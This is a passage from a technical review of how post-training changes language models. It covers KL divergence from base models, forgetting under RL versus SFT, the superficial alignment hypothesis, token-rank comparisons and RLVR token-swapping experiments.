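### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, measured KL from actual base models. They trained Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems with 300 steps of GRPO and no KL penalty. They then gave each base model and its trained version the same preceding text and computed the KL between their next-token distributions at each position, in both directions. The divergence was greatest at the first two tokens of the response and fell sharply after that, whichever model had written the text.

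They published the KL values as curves, but their opening probabilities are enough to work out a minimum. In Olmo-3-7B, training raised the probability of one two-token opening (a full stop with a blank line, then "Okay") from 0.14 to 0.65. If every other opening counts as a single outcome, KL(trained ‖ base) over those two tokens is

0.65 ln(0.65/0.14) + 0.35 ln(0.35/0.86) ≈ 0.68 nats

For Qwen3-14B, where the probability of opening with "Alright," rose from 0.04 to 0.58, the same calculation gives 1.20 nats. Grouping outcomes together never raises a KL, so the real values are at least this high.

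A KL divergence of less than a nat or so at the opening of a response can matter a great deal. When Wang and colleagues had the Olmo base model continue openings written by the trained model, it solved 77.7% of the test problems, compared with 75.1% for the trained model and about 42% for the base model on its own. Olmo's midtraining data helps explain this, because 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in it began with "Okay". Reinforcement learning made the base model much more likely to start a kind of text it had already learned to write. A base model without such data might have to move further.

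The later tokens can still account for most of the total. If the two models differed by only 0.001 nats at each later position, 4,000 tokens of reasoning would add 4 nats, several times the minimum KL at the opening.

Other recent figures come from training runs that started with already post-trained models. *The Imitation Game* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on reasoning data with a penalty of 0.001 and reports a KL below 0.004, apparently per token. It presents this as a sign that the model stayed near its "pretrained distribution", although Qwen3-8B was already post-trained. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on GSM8K over a wide range of settings. In most of these settings, the models moved by no more than 0.3 nats per token.

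Chen and colleagues report whole-response KL values for two small instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Their paper doesn't state the response lengths, but the values are in the hundreds, so they must be totals over many tokens.

| Training | Starting model | What the figure covers | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on mathematics, no penalty (Wang and colleagues) | Olmo-3-7B base | KL(trained ‖ base), first two tokens | at least 0.68 |
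| The same | Qwen3-14B base | KL(trained ‖ base), first two tokens | at least 1.20 |
| GRPO on reasoning data, penalty 0.001 (*The Imitation Game*) | Qwen3-8B, post-trained | Average during training, apparently per token | below 0.004 |
| Fine-tuning on GSM8K (*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*) | Safety-trained models | Per token | mostly 0.3 or less |
| GRPO on three tasks, penalty 0.05 (Chen and colleagues) | Two instruction-tuned models | KL(starting ‖ trained), whole response | 0.4 to 70.6 |
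| SFT on the same tasks (Chen and colleagues) | The same two models | KL(starting ‖ trained), whole response | 3.0 to 1,254.7 |

The rows are hard to compare because some values are per token and others are totals for responses of unknown length. The papers also use "forward" and "reverse" inconsistently. Wang and colleagues call KL(trained ‖ base) the forward KL, but Shenfeld and colleagues use that name for KL(base ‖ trained). Only the first two rows start from a base model, and they describe a short run on mathematics problems, so no row covers the full path from a base model to a finished assistant.

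### RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues proposed that KL predicts forgetting, which would make KL values more meaningful. They fine-tuned dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, using SFT or GRPO with different settings. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty. They measured forgetting by the drop in scores on six unrelated benchmarks, which covered areas such as general knowledge, common sense, coding and following instructions.

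Shenfeld and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning kept their scores on earlier tasks almost unchanged as they improved on the new task. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only by losing older abilities, with the steepest losses in mathematics. When the researchers plotted forgetting against KL(starting ‖ trained), measured on prompts from the new task, a quadratic curve fit the data with an R² of 0.71.

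Their cleaner evidence comes from a toy task. They trained a three-layer network to recognize items of clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. The network answered the parity question by naming a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. They then continued training on the digits alone and measured how much the network forgot about clothing. Over hundreds of runs, the quadratic fit of forgetting against KL had an R² of 0.96. KL in the other direction did nearly as well, at 0.93, while measures of how far the weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58.

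The digit task also shows why the two training methods might move a model by different amounts. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network gives the even digits a total probability of 0.8, including 0.1 for the label "0". The closest distribution that is always correct sets the odd digits' probabilities to zero and divides the even digits' probabilities by 0.8. Its KL(new ‖ starting) is −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats. Suppose instead that the SFT data labels every even digit "0". A network that learns this perfectly is just as accurate, but its KL is −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats.

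Reinforcement learning tends towards the nearer solution because the model generates its own answers and training reinforces the correct ones. Correct answers that were already common get reinforced more often. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training ends at the correct distribution with the smallest KL from the starting model, even without a penalty. This partly answers the objection in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. The objective doesn't include the starting model, but training begins there and draws its examples from it. Real neural networks don't satisfy all the conditions, so the proof is only a guide to how they behave.

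Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea directly by working out the closest correct labels for each digit, which they called an oracle, and using them for SFT. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they deliberately changed the target distribution and forgetting changed with it. They could run the test only in the toy task, since nobody can list all the correct answers to a mathematics question along with their probabilities.

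In the language-model experiments, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o wrote the SFT answers for mathematics and chemistry, so the comparison with GRPO changed both the training method and the source of the answers. A further test on the chemistry task suggests that the source is what matters. A simple method that reinforced only the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while an offline method that also learned from bad examples by another model behaved like SFT.

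Shenfeld and colleagues use "base model" to mean the instruction-tuned Qwen, so their result concerns movement from one post-trained model to another. They define forgetting as a drop in benchmark scores. They acknowledged that a score can fall merely because a model has picked up a different answer format, so they also compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means the same structure, the reinforcement learning model scored 0.94 against the starting model and the SFT model scored 0.56, which makes a mere formatting problem less likely. The comparison doesn't measure changes in a disposition such as concern for unmentioned consequences, and the paper reports that the relation between KL and forgetting is unknown at frontier scale.

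### Where the relation weakens

Chen and colleagues checked the relation on models they had trained for another purpose. They taught each model one of three tasks: following instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or solving arithmetic puzzles with a target number to reach. They then measured the average drop in percentage points across the other tasks, harder mathematics and two safety tests. One form of SFT used answers from a much larger Llama model, and another, "self-SFT", used the starting model's own correct answers. Each cell below gives the KL, followed by the percentage points lost on other tasks.

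| Starting model and method | Instructions | General knowledge | Arithmetic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, self-SFT | 52.4 / 6.9 | 39.3 / 34.6 | 796.7 / 25.3 |
| Llama 1B, SFT | 61.1 / 26.2 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 |
| Llama 1B, GRPO | 2.6 / 1.6 | 4.1 / 0.3 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, self-SFT | 25.0 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 14.0 | 896.1 / 19.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT | 47.8 / 6.2 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 846.6 / 29.5 |
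| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 1.5 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

GRPO had the lowest losses everywhere and nearly always the lowest KL, as RL's Razor would predict. But across all 18 runs, the correlation between KL and loss was only 0.52, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation. For example, Llama lost nothing under GRPO on the puzzles despite a KL of 70.6, while Qwen lost 14 points under self-SFT on general knowledge with a KL of 3.0.

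KL works better here for ranking runs by forgetting within a single task. On instruction following, it ranks all six runs correctly. It works worst for comparing runs across tasks, because the puzzle runs have much larger KL values than the rest, perhaps partly due to their longer responses.

The self-SFT rows fit poorly with the simplest version of the theory. A model that imitates its own correct answers is trained toward almost exactly the target that Shenfeld and colleagues identified as nearest to the base model. In most of these runs it still moved a long way and forgot a good deal, so a nearby target evidently doesn't guarantee that the trained model ends up nearby. Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced the forgetting but also held back the new skill. Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data worked better, giving a similar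 gain with little or no forgetting.

They illustrate the difference with a simulated distribution that has two peaks, an old one for existing knowledge and a new one for the task being learned. The SFT objective stretched the new peak towards its target and drew probability away from the old one. The reinforcement learning objective moved the new peak across and left the old one mostly unchanged. But when the target was further away, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting too, so its good record on modest tasks may not extend to training that requires a much bigger change.

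Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, found no reliable relation between KL and forgetting. They trained instruction-tuned models on new documents, either invented news stories or biomedical texts, and compared the KL per token on those documents with declines in instruction following and mathematics. All four correlations were positive for the news stories, between 0.22 and 0.54, but three of the four were negative for the biomedical texts, with the lowest at −0.55.

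Each figure is based on only about six runs, so correlations of this size could easily arise by chance. None of the runs used reinforcement learning, so they lacked the contrast that produced much of the pattern in the other two studies. The result is best read as a failure to find the relation in a new setting, not as proof that it doesn't exist.

They also found that training on the documents mostly damaged skills the models had gained in post-training, which bears more directly on distance from the base. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 27.4 on hard mathematics as a base model, 49.9 after post-training and 24.5 after ordinary fine-tuning on the news stories. On a set of reasoning questions, post-training had lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 56.5 to 47.4, and training on the news stories raised it back to 53.9. Across tasks, the size of the post-training gain correlated with the size of the later loss at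 0.56 to 0.98, depending on the model.

Those correlations are somewhat inflated because both quantities are differences from the same post-trained score, so any error in that score moves them in the same direction. But that error is too small to explain drops of 25 points. Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning moves a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. If so, KL from an instruction-tuned starting model can rise while the distance to the actual base model shrinks, and a reader who mistakes the starting model for the base will get the direction of movement wrong.

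*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the loss on an old task has an upper bound that depends on the KL measured on text from that task, which helps explain why the studies disagree. Keeping the KL low on the new task protects old abilities only if the two kinds of text are similar enough. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task because a language model has far too many old abilities to test them all. Their shortcut may work for only some pairs of tasks. Some later theory doesn't help settle this because it assumes the relation between KL and forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), for example, lists a "KL-forgetting law" among its assumptions.

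The runs in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* come closest to testing a disposition. Safety-trained models were fine-tuned on school mathematics, and their scores for both safety and helpfulness fell as the KL per token grew. The KL was measured from the safety-trained model, so the scores show recently trained behaviour weakening. They don't show whether the models also lost anything the original base model had learned from human text.

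## Which tokens change between a base model and its chat version

Comparing two models one token position at a time shows whether they differ slightly at every token or greatly at a few, which a KL total for the whole response doesn't show. In the best-known comparison of this kind, a base model and its chat version agreed on most tokens, and many researchers took this as evidence that post-training mostly changes style.

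### Base rank

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first had a chat model answer a question by greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable token. They then went through the answer position by position. At each one, they gave the base model the question and everything the chat model had written so far, and looked up where the chat model's next token stood in the base model's ranking. That place is the token's base rank, and it sorts positions into three groups:

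- Unshifted (base rank 1): the base model's top choice is the same token.
- Marginal (base rank 2 or 3): the base model could easily produce the token if it were sampling.
- Shifted (base rank 4 or lower down the list): the base model would be unlikely to produce it.

In the earlier answer "The capital of France is Paris", "The" might be shifted and every later word unshifted. Real answers show a similar pattern.

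Across 1,000 test prompts, 77.7% of the tokens written by Llama-2-7B-Chat were the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. Lin and colleagues also compared Llama-2 with Vicuna, a chat model made from it by SFT, and Mistral 7B with its official SFT version. They report that 5–7% of tokens in the three pairs were shifted, meaning they fell outside the base model's top three, although the 92.2% figure implies 7.8% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. At 5–7%, a 250-token answer has roughly 12 to 18 shifted tokens.

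Most of the shifted tokens were discourse markers and disclaimers. They included "Thank" and "Here" at the start of answers, "However", "cannot", the "1" that begins a numbered list, and the first token of "Remember", which introduces a closing reminder. In an answer about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and most details of its weight and length were unshifted.

The two models also differed less later in the response. The KL divergence between their next-token distributions fell, and the base model's probability for the chat model's token rose to almost 1 near the end. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's token had an average rank below 5 in the base model's distribution.

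These proportions depend on the kind of training. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that SFT on mathematics changed token ranks at many more positions than reinforcement learning did. *The Imitation Game* applied the base-rank method to models trained on reasoning data with SFT and with reinforcement learning. It reported that the tokens shifted by reinforcement learning were closely tied to calculation and decision-making, so they were not just markers of style.

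### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) had already proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining. Post-training, which they call alignment, then only teaches the model which format to use in conversation, out of the many it has already learned. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

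To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on exactly 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of the examples came from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. The prompts were varied, but the answers had a uniform style. On 300 test prompts, people rated the model's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Google's Bard's in 58%.

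The result shows that a small dataset can produce a likeable assistant, though not a consistently safe one. The training set included 13 refusals or partial refusals. The finished model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, a sample too small to give a reliable rate. Zhou and colleagues noticed that the model was more likely to respond unsafely when the malicious intent was implicit.

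Lin and colleagues saw their token comparison as more direct support for the hypothesis. They argued that the knowledge in an answer came mostly from the base model and that post-training supplied the manner of an assistant. They then tried to get the same manner without further training, using a prompt called URIAL. It contains general instructions and three example exchanges, about 1,000 tokens in total. In one exchange, a user asks how best to torture a friend who stole some money, and the reply offers comfort, explains the ethical problem and suggests something constructive.

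GPT-4 scored the resulting answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and factuality, and ChatGPT scored their safety. The Mistral 7B base model averaged 4.63 with this prompt, compared with 4.44 for its official SFT version. The Llama-2 70B base model also scored slightly higher than its chat version (4.74 to 4.67), but the 7B base model scored lower than its chat version (4.33 to 4.47). The prompt had a particularly large effect on safety, raising Llama-2 7B's score from 1.57 with a bare question template to 4.29. Lin and colleagues thought that models might still need training for coding, mathematics and use as interactive agents.

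Other work supports the idea that base models can already produce assistant-like answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) found that prompting could make base models give responses resembling those of their aligned versions. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five base models on prompts alone, with no training signal from the responses. The models often became better at following instructions, which would be hard to explain if the ability had to come from imitating answers.

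But when Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried the three-example prompt on more models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, it did less well. They used MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a judge model scores a model's first answer and its reply to a follow-up question, each out of 10.

| Base model | Prompted base: first answer / follow-up | Tuned version: first answer / follow-up |
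|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 6.61 | 7.37 / 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 / 5.86 | 7.31 / 6.39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 / 4.65 | 8.29 / 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 5.09 | 8.96 / 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 5.04 | 8.96 / 9.03 |

The prompted base beat the tuned version on the first answer for only two of the nine models tested, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1, both of which had been in the original study. The follow-up scores were worse for every model, partly because the prompt showed only single exchanges. Extending the prompt's examples to two turns raised the follow-up score of the Llama-3.1-8B base from 5.31 to 6.44, though the tuned version scored 7.73.

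### Tests of the hypothesis

Whether the hypothesis holds depends partly on what counts as a capability. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, took it to imply that a few examples should bring a model close to its best performance. They fine-tuned Mistral and differently sized Llama base models on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, coding and other tasks. Formatting errors largely disappeared after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. They concluded that the hypothesis was "at best, an over-simplification".

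They also found that a judge can prefer the less accurate model. Llama-3 8B solved 14.7% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems after training on the 1,000 LIMA examples, and 46.5% after training on 1,000 mathematics examples. Yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers on 84.4% of the problems and the mathematics-trained model's on 0.24%. Much of the early support for the hypothesis came from preference scores, so some of it may reflect judges' preference for chat-style answers.

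Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, looked inside the network for the boundary between style and deeper changes. They retrained only the last layer of Llama-2 base models to match the chat versions' predictions. This layer turns the model's internal representation of the text into scores for the next token. On their tests, retraining it recovered all of the chat models' gains in safety and in avoiding toxic language, but an average of 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness.

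One of their examples is a problem about a bakery bill. The base model added up three prices without multiplying by the quantities. With the retrained last layer, it set out the steps properly and got the three subtotals right, but then gave their sum as $894. The chat model gave the correct sum, $694. At that position the base model ranked the digit 8 highest and the chat model ranked 6 highest, so whether the answer was right depended on a single shifted token that had nothing to do with style.

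The base and chat models differed most over roughly the first ten tokens, but retraining the last layer removed nearly all of that difference. Later differences were smaller but harder to remove. The size of a change at a given position is therefore a poor guide to how deep in the network it lies.

Reasoning models don't show the same steady fading. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained to reason like DeepSeek R1, write solutions to mathematics and science problems. They then checked how often smaller Qwen models had a different top choice from the reasoning model. The mismatch rate for both a base model and an ordinary instruction-tuned model fell to about 0.2 early in the response, then rose and stayed around 0.3. When ordinary instruction-tuned models were compared with base models instead, the rate fell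 and stayed low.

The smaller models had only 1.5 billion parameters, so their size could explain some of the mismatch. But a reasoning model of the same size matched the large one much more closely throughout, which suggests that training was an important cause. Li and colleagues found the mismatches concentrated at the start of sentences, on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". They call these stylistic, but "wait" often begins a check of the previous step, so leaving it out could change the answer.

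The strongest recent case for the hypothesis comes from Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They replace the vague word "superficial" with a quantity that researchers can estimate. If θ is a model's weights and δ is a target score on task T, then

C(T at score δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that reaches δ on T when it has access to θ

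The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra weights. Under the hypothesis, a short program is enough for many complex tasks once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers tried many methods and recorded the length and score of each program. They used the model itself to compress the prompts and training data.

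Without adaptation, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. The base models were checkpoints from before midtraining, so the instruction data that Olmo's developers added in that phase can't explain the gains.

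This also answers part of the earlier criticism, because reaching a good score can take very little information even when the last few points take a great deal. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a program of about 150 kilobytes was enough for Olmo3-32B to reach 78.4%, and that much longer programs hardly improved on this. They also object to the last-layer test. On their measure, retraining the output layer needed a long program and gave low accuracy, and they see no reason to restrict superficial knowledge to what one layer can recover.

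Post-training still had a substantial effect in these results. The Olmo3-7B base model needed about 5 million bits of adaptation to reach its best GSM8K score, whereas programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the post-trained model. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8%. The post-training data included the training sets for these tasks, which may explain some of the change.

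Together, these tests make the claim about knowledge fairly convincing for many tasks, but the claim that post-training teaches only format looks too strong. We can learn little about dispositions from either claim. A program's length measures how much information it takes to adapt a model, but even a short instruction such as "Delete the largest folders and never ask first", which fits easily within 545 bytes, can change behaviour a great deal.

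### Rank and probability

In the earlier three-token example, "yes" is the top token in both models, so the position counts as unshifted by base rank. But the probability of "yes" rises from 0.5 in the base model to 0.9 in the tuned model, and the KL is 0.37 nats. If ten positions in a row had these probabilities, sampling would produce all ten top tokens about 35% of the time from the tuned model and about 0.1% of the time from the base model, even though every position counts as unshifted.

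Base rank can also exaggerate a change. Suppose the base model assigns probabilities of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 to four possible openings, and the tuned model swaps the first and last probabilities. The tuned model's most likely opening now has a base rank of 4, so the position counts as shifted, even though the KL is less than 0.002 nats.

*Sparse but Critical* reports that the tuned and base models still had the same top token at about 30% of the positions where reinforcement learning had substantially changed the next-token distribution. The tuned model's top token was among the base model's top three at more than 80% of these positions for one tuned model and more than 90% for another.

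The difference is easy to miss under greedy decoding, which uses only the top token. Zhao and colleagues found that the Mistral-7B v0.2 base model followed instructions reasonably well without examples when they used greedy decoding and a penalty on repetition. Its first-answer score was 6.61, close to the 7.00 it reached with the three-example prompt. The base model's performance depended heavily on temperature, which controls how often less probable tokens are picked, while the tuned model did about equally well at every setting they tried. Post-training had evidently made poor continuations less probable, which a comparison of top tokens wouldn't detect.

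### The chat model's earlier words

At every position after the first, the base model in this test is given preceding words that it didn't generate. Lin and colleagues point out that a base model can answer correctly and fluently once it is given the opening "Thank you for asking! The". They reasonably take this as evidence that the base model already had the knowledge, but the opening also indicates that a helpful answer is under way. Without it, a base model may just write more questions, as in the Paris example.

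The 77.7% figure therefore measures how well the base model continues the chat model's answers, not how alike the two models' own answers are. Similarly, in the previous section's mathematics experiment with Olmo, the base model solved far more problems when it continued openings written by the trained model.

Conditioning on the earlier words also helps explain why the shift fades later in an answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) assumes that a base model already continues consistently from whatever opening it receives. If so, the first updates of SFT or DPO mostly change early positions and have little effect on late ones. A low KL late in an answer may simply mean that the beginning has already determined what comes next.

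The base rank of tokens in chat answers also can't show which tokens post-training has made improbable, because a chat model using greedy decoding never writes them. A fuller comparison would also have the chat model score text that the base model writes by itself.

### Few tokens and large effects

Whether a chat model refuses a request can depend heavily on the first few tokens of its answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B on harmful requests, each followed by a harmful answer written by another model. The KL divergence between the two versions was much higher at the first few tokens of the answer than at later ones.

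They then had the base models answer 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 judged 68.6% of the Llama-2 base model's answers harmful. When they made it begin each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis in one sense, because the base models could already continue a refusal. But it weakens the inference from few changed tokens to a small change in behaviour. An opening of about six tokens would be only 3% of a 200-token answer, but adding it changed the responses from mostly harmful to almost entirely harmless. The base models usually gave a harmful answer unless the refusal was started for them, so the result doesn't show that they tended to refuse on their own.

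The same could happen with an agent clearing disk space. In a 300-token plan, the two models might agree on every token except one, where the base model would have written "list" and the tuned model writes "delete". More than 99% of the positions would be unshifted, but the one that changed would determine whether the agent deleted the photographs.

Safety training can change a model's predictions throughout a response, not just at the opening. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a method for training reasoning models to work out whether a request is safe. The KL divergence between the model before and after training stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts, but was very low on general prompts. Measuring this model only on general prompts would therefore make it appear almost unchanged.

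### The positions of greatest disagreement

Since a few tokens can matter so much, an obvious approach is to look for the positions where two models disagree most and see what follows. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tried this on two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using prompts from real conversations. The two versions are both post-trained, so the experiment tests the method rather than the effect of turning a base model into an assistant. Each position received the score

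KL ÷ (entropy of the first model + entropy of the second model)

so that places where both models were merely unsure would count for less. From each of the highest-scoring positions, both models wrote 20 short continuations, and another language model described how they differed.

Most of the differences were in formatting. In a linear algebra problem, one version put a formula between double dollar signs in all 20 continuations, and the other always used single ones. Such positions score highly because each model gives almost all of its probability to its own convention. A choice between asking the user and deleting a file could easily score lower if both models split their probability more evenly between the two.

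These two versions may have had few deeper differences to find, so the experiment doesn't prove that the method missed something important. When the same study compared whole responses from the two versions, it also found mostly differences in layout and presentation, such as a rise in table use from 0.7% to 13.9%.

A separate test in the study used a model with a known fault, a version of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Comparing whole responses revealed that the fine-tuned model gave harmful advice, but the judge saw this difference on only 3.4% of 500 ordinary prompts. In each of those cases, the fine-tuned model gave the worse advice. The change in response length was far more visible, with the fine-tuned model averaging 68 tokens and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct averaging 496.

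## Where reinforcement learning for reasoning changes token choices

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes a model's next-token predictions at few positions, yet it can multiply its score on hard mathematics problems. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared the Qwen2.5-32B base model with two versions trained by RLVR. One was trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and the other, SimpleRL, was trained with GRPO under tighter limits. The team had each trained model write 32 responses to every AIME problem and measured the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence between the trained and base models' next-token distributions at each position.

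The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. On average it was highest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose a little at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual responses also had isolated large changes elsewhere. The token itself was a weak predictor of change. For example, "the" was among the most frequent tokens at changed positions, but the two models' predictions were nearly the same at most of its occurrences.

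These shares depend partly on how the team measured them. Before comparing the models, they kept only each model's most probable tokens, stopping once these reached 70% of the total probability, as their sampling software did. If the base model gives "so" a probability of 0.75 and the trained model gives it 0.99, both shortened lists contain only "so" and the divergence is zero. A divergence of zero fairly describes the text these settings produce, but it misses the change in the full distributions. The team repeated the measurement on estimates of the full distributions and still found that most positions had hardly changed.

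In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fewer positions changed but the largest changes became larger when the team lowered DAPO's limit on probability increases from 28% to 20% per batch.

### Swapping tokens between the models

To test whether the few changed positions account for the accuracy gain, the team mixed the two models within a single response. In forward cross-sampling, the base model generates the response while the trained model also runs at every position. Wherever the JS divergence exceeds a threshold, between 0.03 and 0.1 nats in the Qwen runs, the next token comes from the trained model instead. After a set number of swaps, the base model finishes alone. Reverse cross-sampling exchanges the two models' roles.

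| Model writing the response | Source of swapped tokens | AIME year | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 2024 | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → over 25% |
| Base | SimpleRL | 2025 | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% → over 14% |
| Base | DAPO | 2024 | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% |
| Base | DAPO | 2025 | 230 (6.5%) | 5% → over 33% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 2024 | 29 (5%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
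| SimpleRL | Base | 2025 | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% → under 4% |
| DAPO | Base | 2024 | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
| DAPO | Base | 2025 | 181 (9.9%) | 32% → under 4.5% |

The counts exclude swaps that left the token unchanged. The percentages are averages over responses written by a mixture of two models, so they may differ from the share of under 2% measured on SimpleRL's own text.

On the 2024 problems, 38 tokens from SimpleRL were enough to raise the base model to SimpleRL's level, and 29 tokens from the base model were enough to remove SimpleRL's whole gain. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, and even the first few had a measurable effect. As a control, inserting DAPO's tokens at random positions raised accuracy much more slowly. Accuracy therefore depends on whether the swaps are made where the models disagree, as well as on how many tokens come from the better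 model.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the base model is only 38 tokens away from solving these problems by itself. The trained model runs at every position, decides with the base model's help where the two disagree, and supplies the tokens there. If the software swapped every token above a very low threshold, the mixture would be almost identical to the trained model by construction. The team proved a limit for a version of the rule that uses KL instead of JS:

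KL(mixture ‖ trained) ≤ threshold × average number of positions left unswapped

With a threshold of 0.03 nats and 950 unswapped positions, the limit is 28.5 nats. That is far too loose to guarantee similar accuracy, so the recovery is an empirical result that the experiment's design did not ensure.

The reverse test is a little harder to interpret. On the 2025 problems, accuracy fell slightly below the base model's own, so mixing two models may itself reduce accuracy. Most of the inserted base tokens were plausible, and many would seem interchangeable with the originals to a human reader, so reading the list of changed tokens might not reveal that they mattered.

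The team also tried to use the finding in training. Giving extra weight to the tokens whose probabilities were changing most raised average accuracy on three mathematics tests from 42.5% to 45.1%, but giving extra weight to those changing least raised it to 44.9%. This experiment therefore gives little reason to concentrate training on the tokens that change most.

### The comparison with supervised fine-tuning

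When the Qwen team trained the same 32B base model by SFT on 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek R1, far more positions changed than under RL, and they were spread through the whole response. SFT also more often promoted tokens that had low probability under the base model. The source of the training text may explain some of this difference, as in Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry experiment.

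*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* compares reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) more closely, using the same mathematics questions to train Qwen3-14B-Base with each method. The reinforcement learning version was rewarded for correct answers, while the SFT versions imitated correct answers by the larger Qwen3-32B. Tokens written by the reinforcement learning version moved an average of 0.98 places from their rank in the base model, compared with 10.6 for an SFT version trained on answers without extended reasoning.

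| Test | Base score | Reinforcement learning: KL / score | SFT without extended reasoning: KL / score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 0.084 / 87.8 | 0.372 / 77.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 0.019 / 70.0 | 0.283 / 41.4 |

On mathematics, the SFT version moved more than four times as far by KL as the reinforcement learning version but gained only 17 points, compared with 27. On instruction following, the version that moved farther lost 28 points. A reader could not tell from the KL values alone which of these score changes were improvements or which was the largest.

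The study's examples also show why raw counts of shifted tokens can be misleading. When asked for a resignation email, the reinforcement learning version wrote a response with 14 shifted tokens, while an SFT response had 158. But the SFT response included a lot of deliberation, with repeated uses of "Wait", so some of the difference comes from the extra text.

The share of changed tokens is a poor guide to how much behaviour changed. SimpleRL left more than 98% of positions nearly unchanged but tripled accuracy on the 2024 AIME. The share counts a harmless change of wording the same as a change of method, and it doesn't measure how a changed token affects the text that follows.

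### Tokens the base model already considered

At the positions that changed substantially, RLVR mostly moved probability among candidates that the base model already ranked highly. The Qwen team found that the DAPO-trained model's first choice had a probability below 1% under the base model at only about 5% of these positions, and that this almost never happened with SimpleRL. Consistent with this, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR changed the final output distribution but not the internal representations of arithmetic errors.

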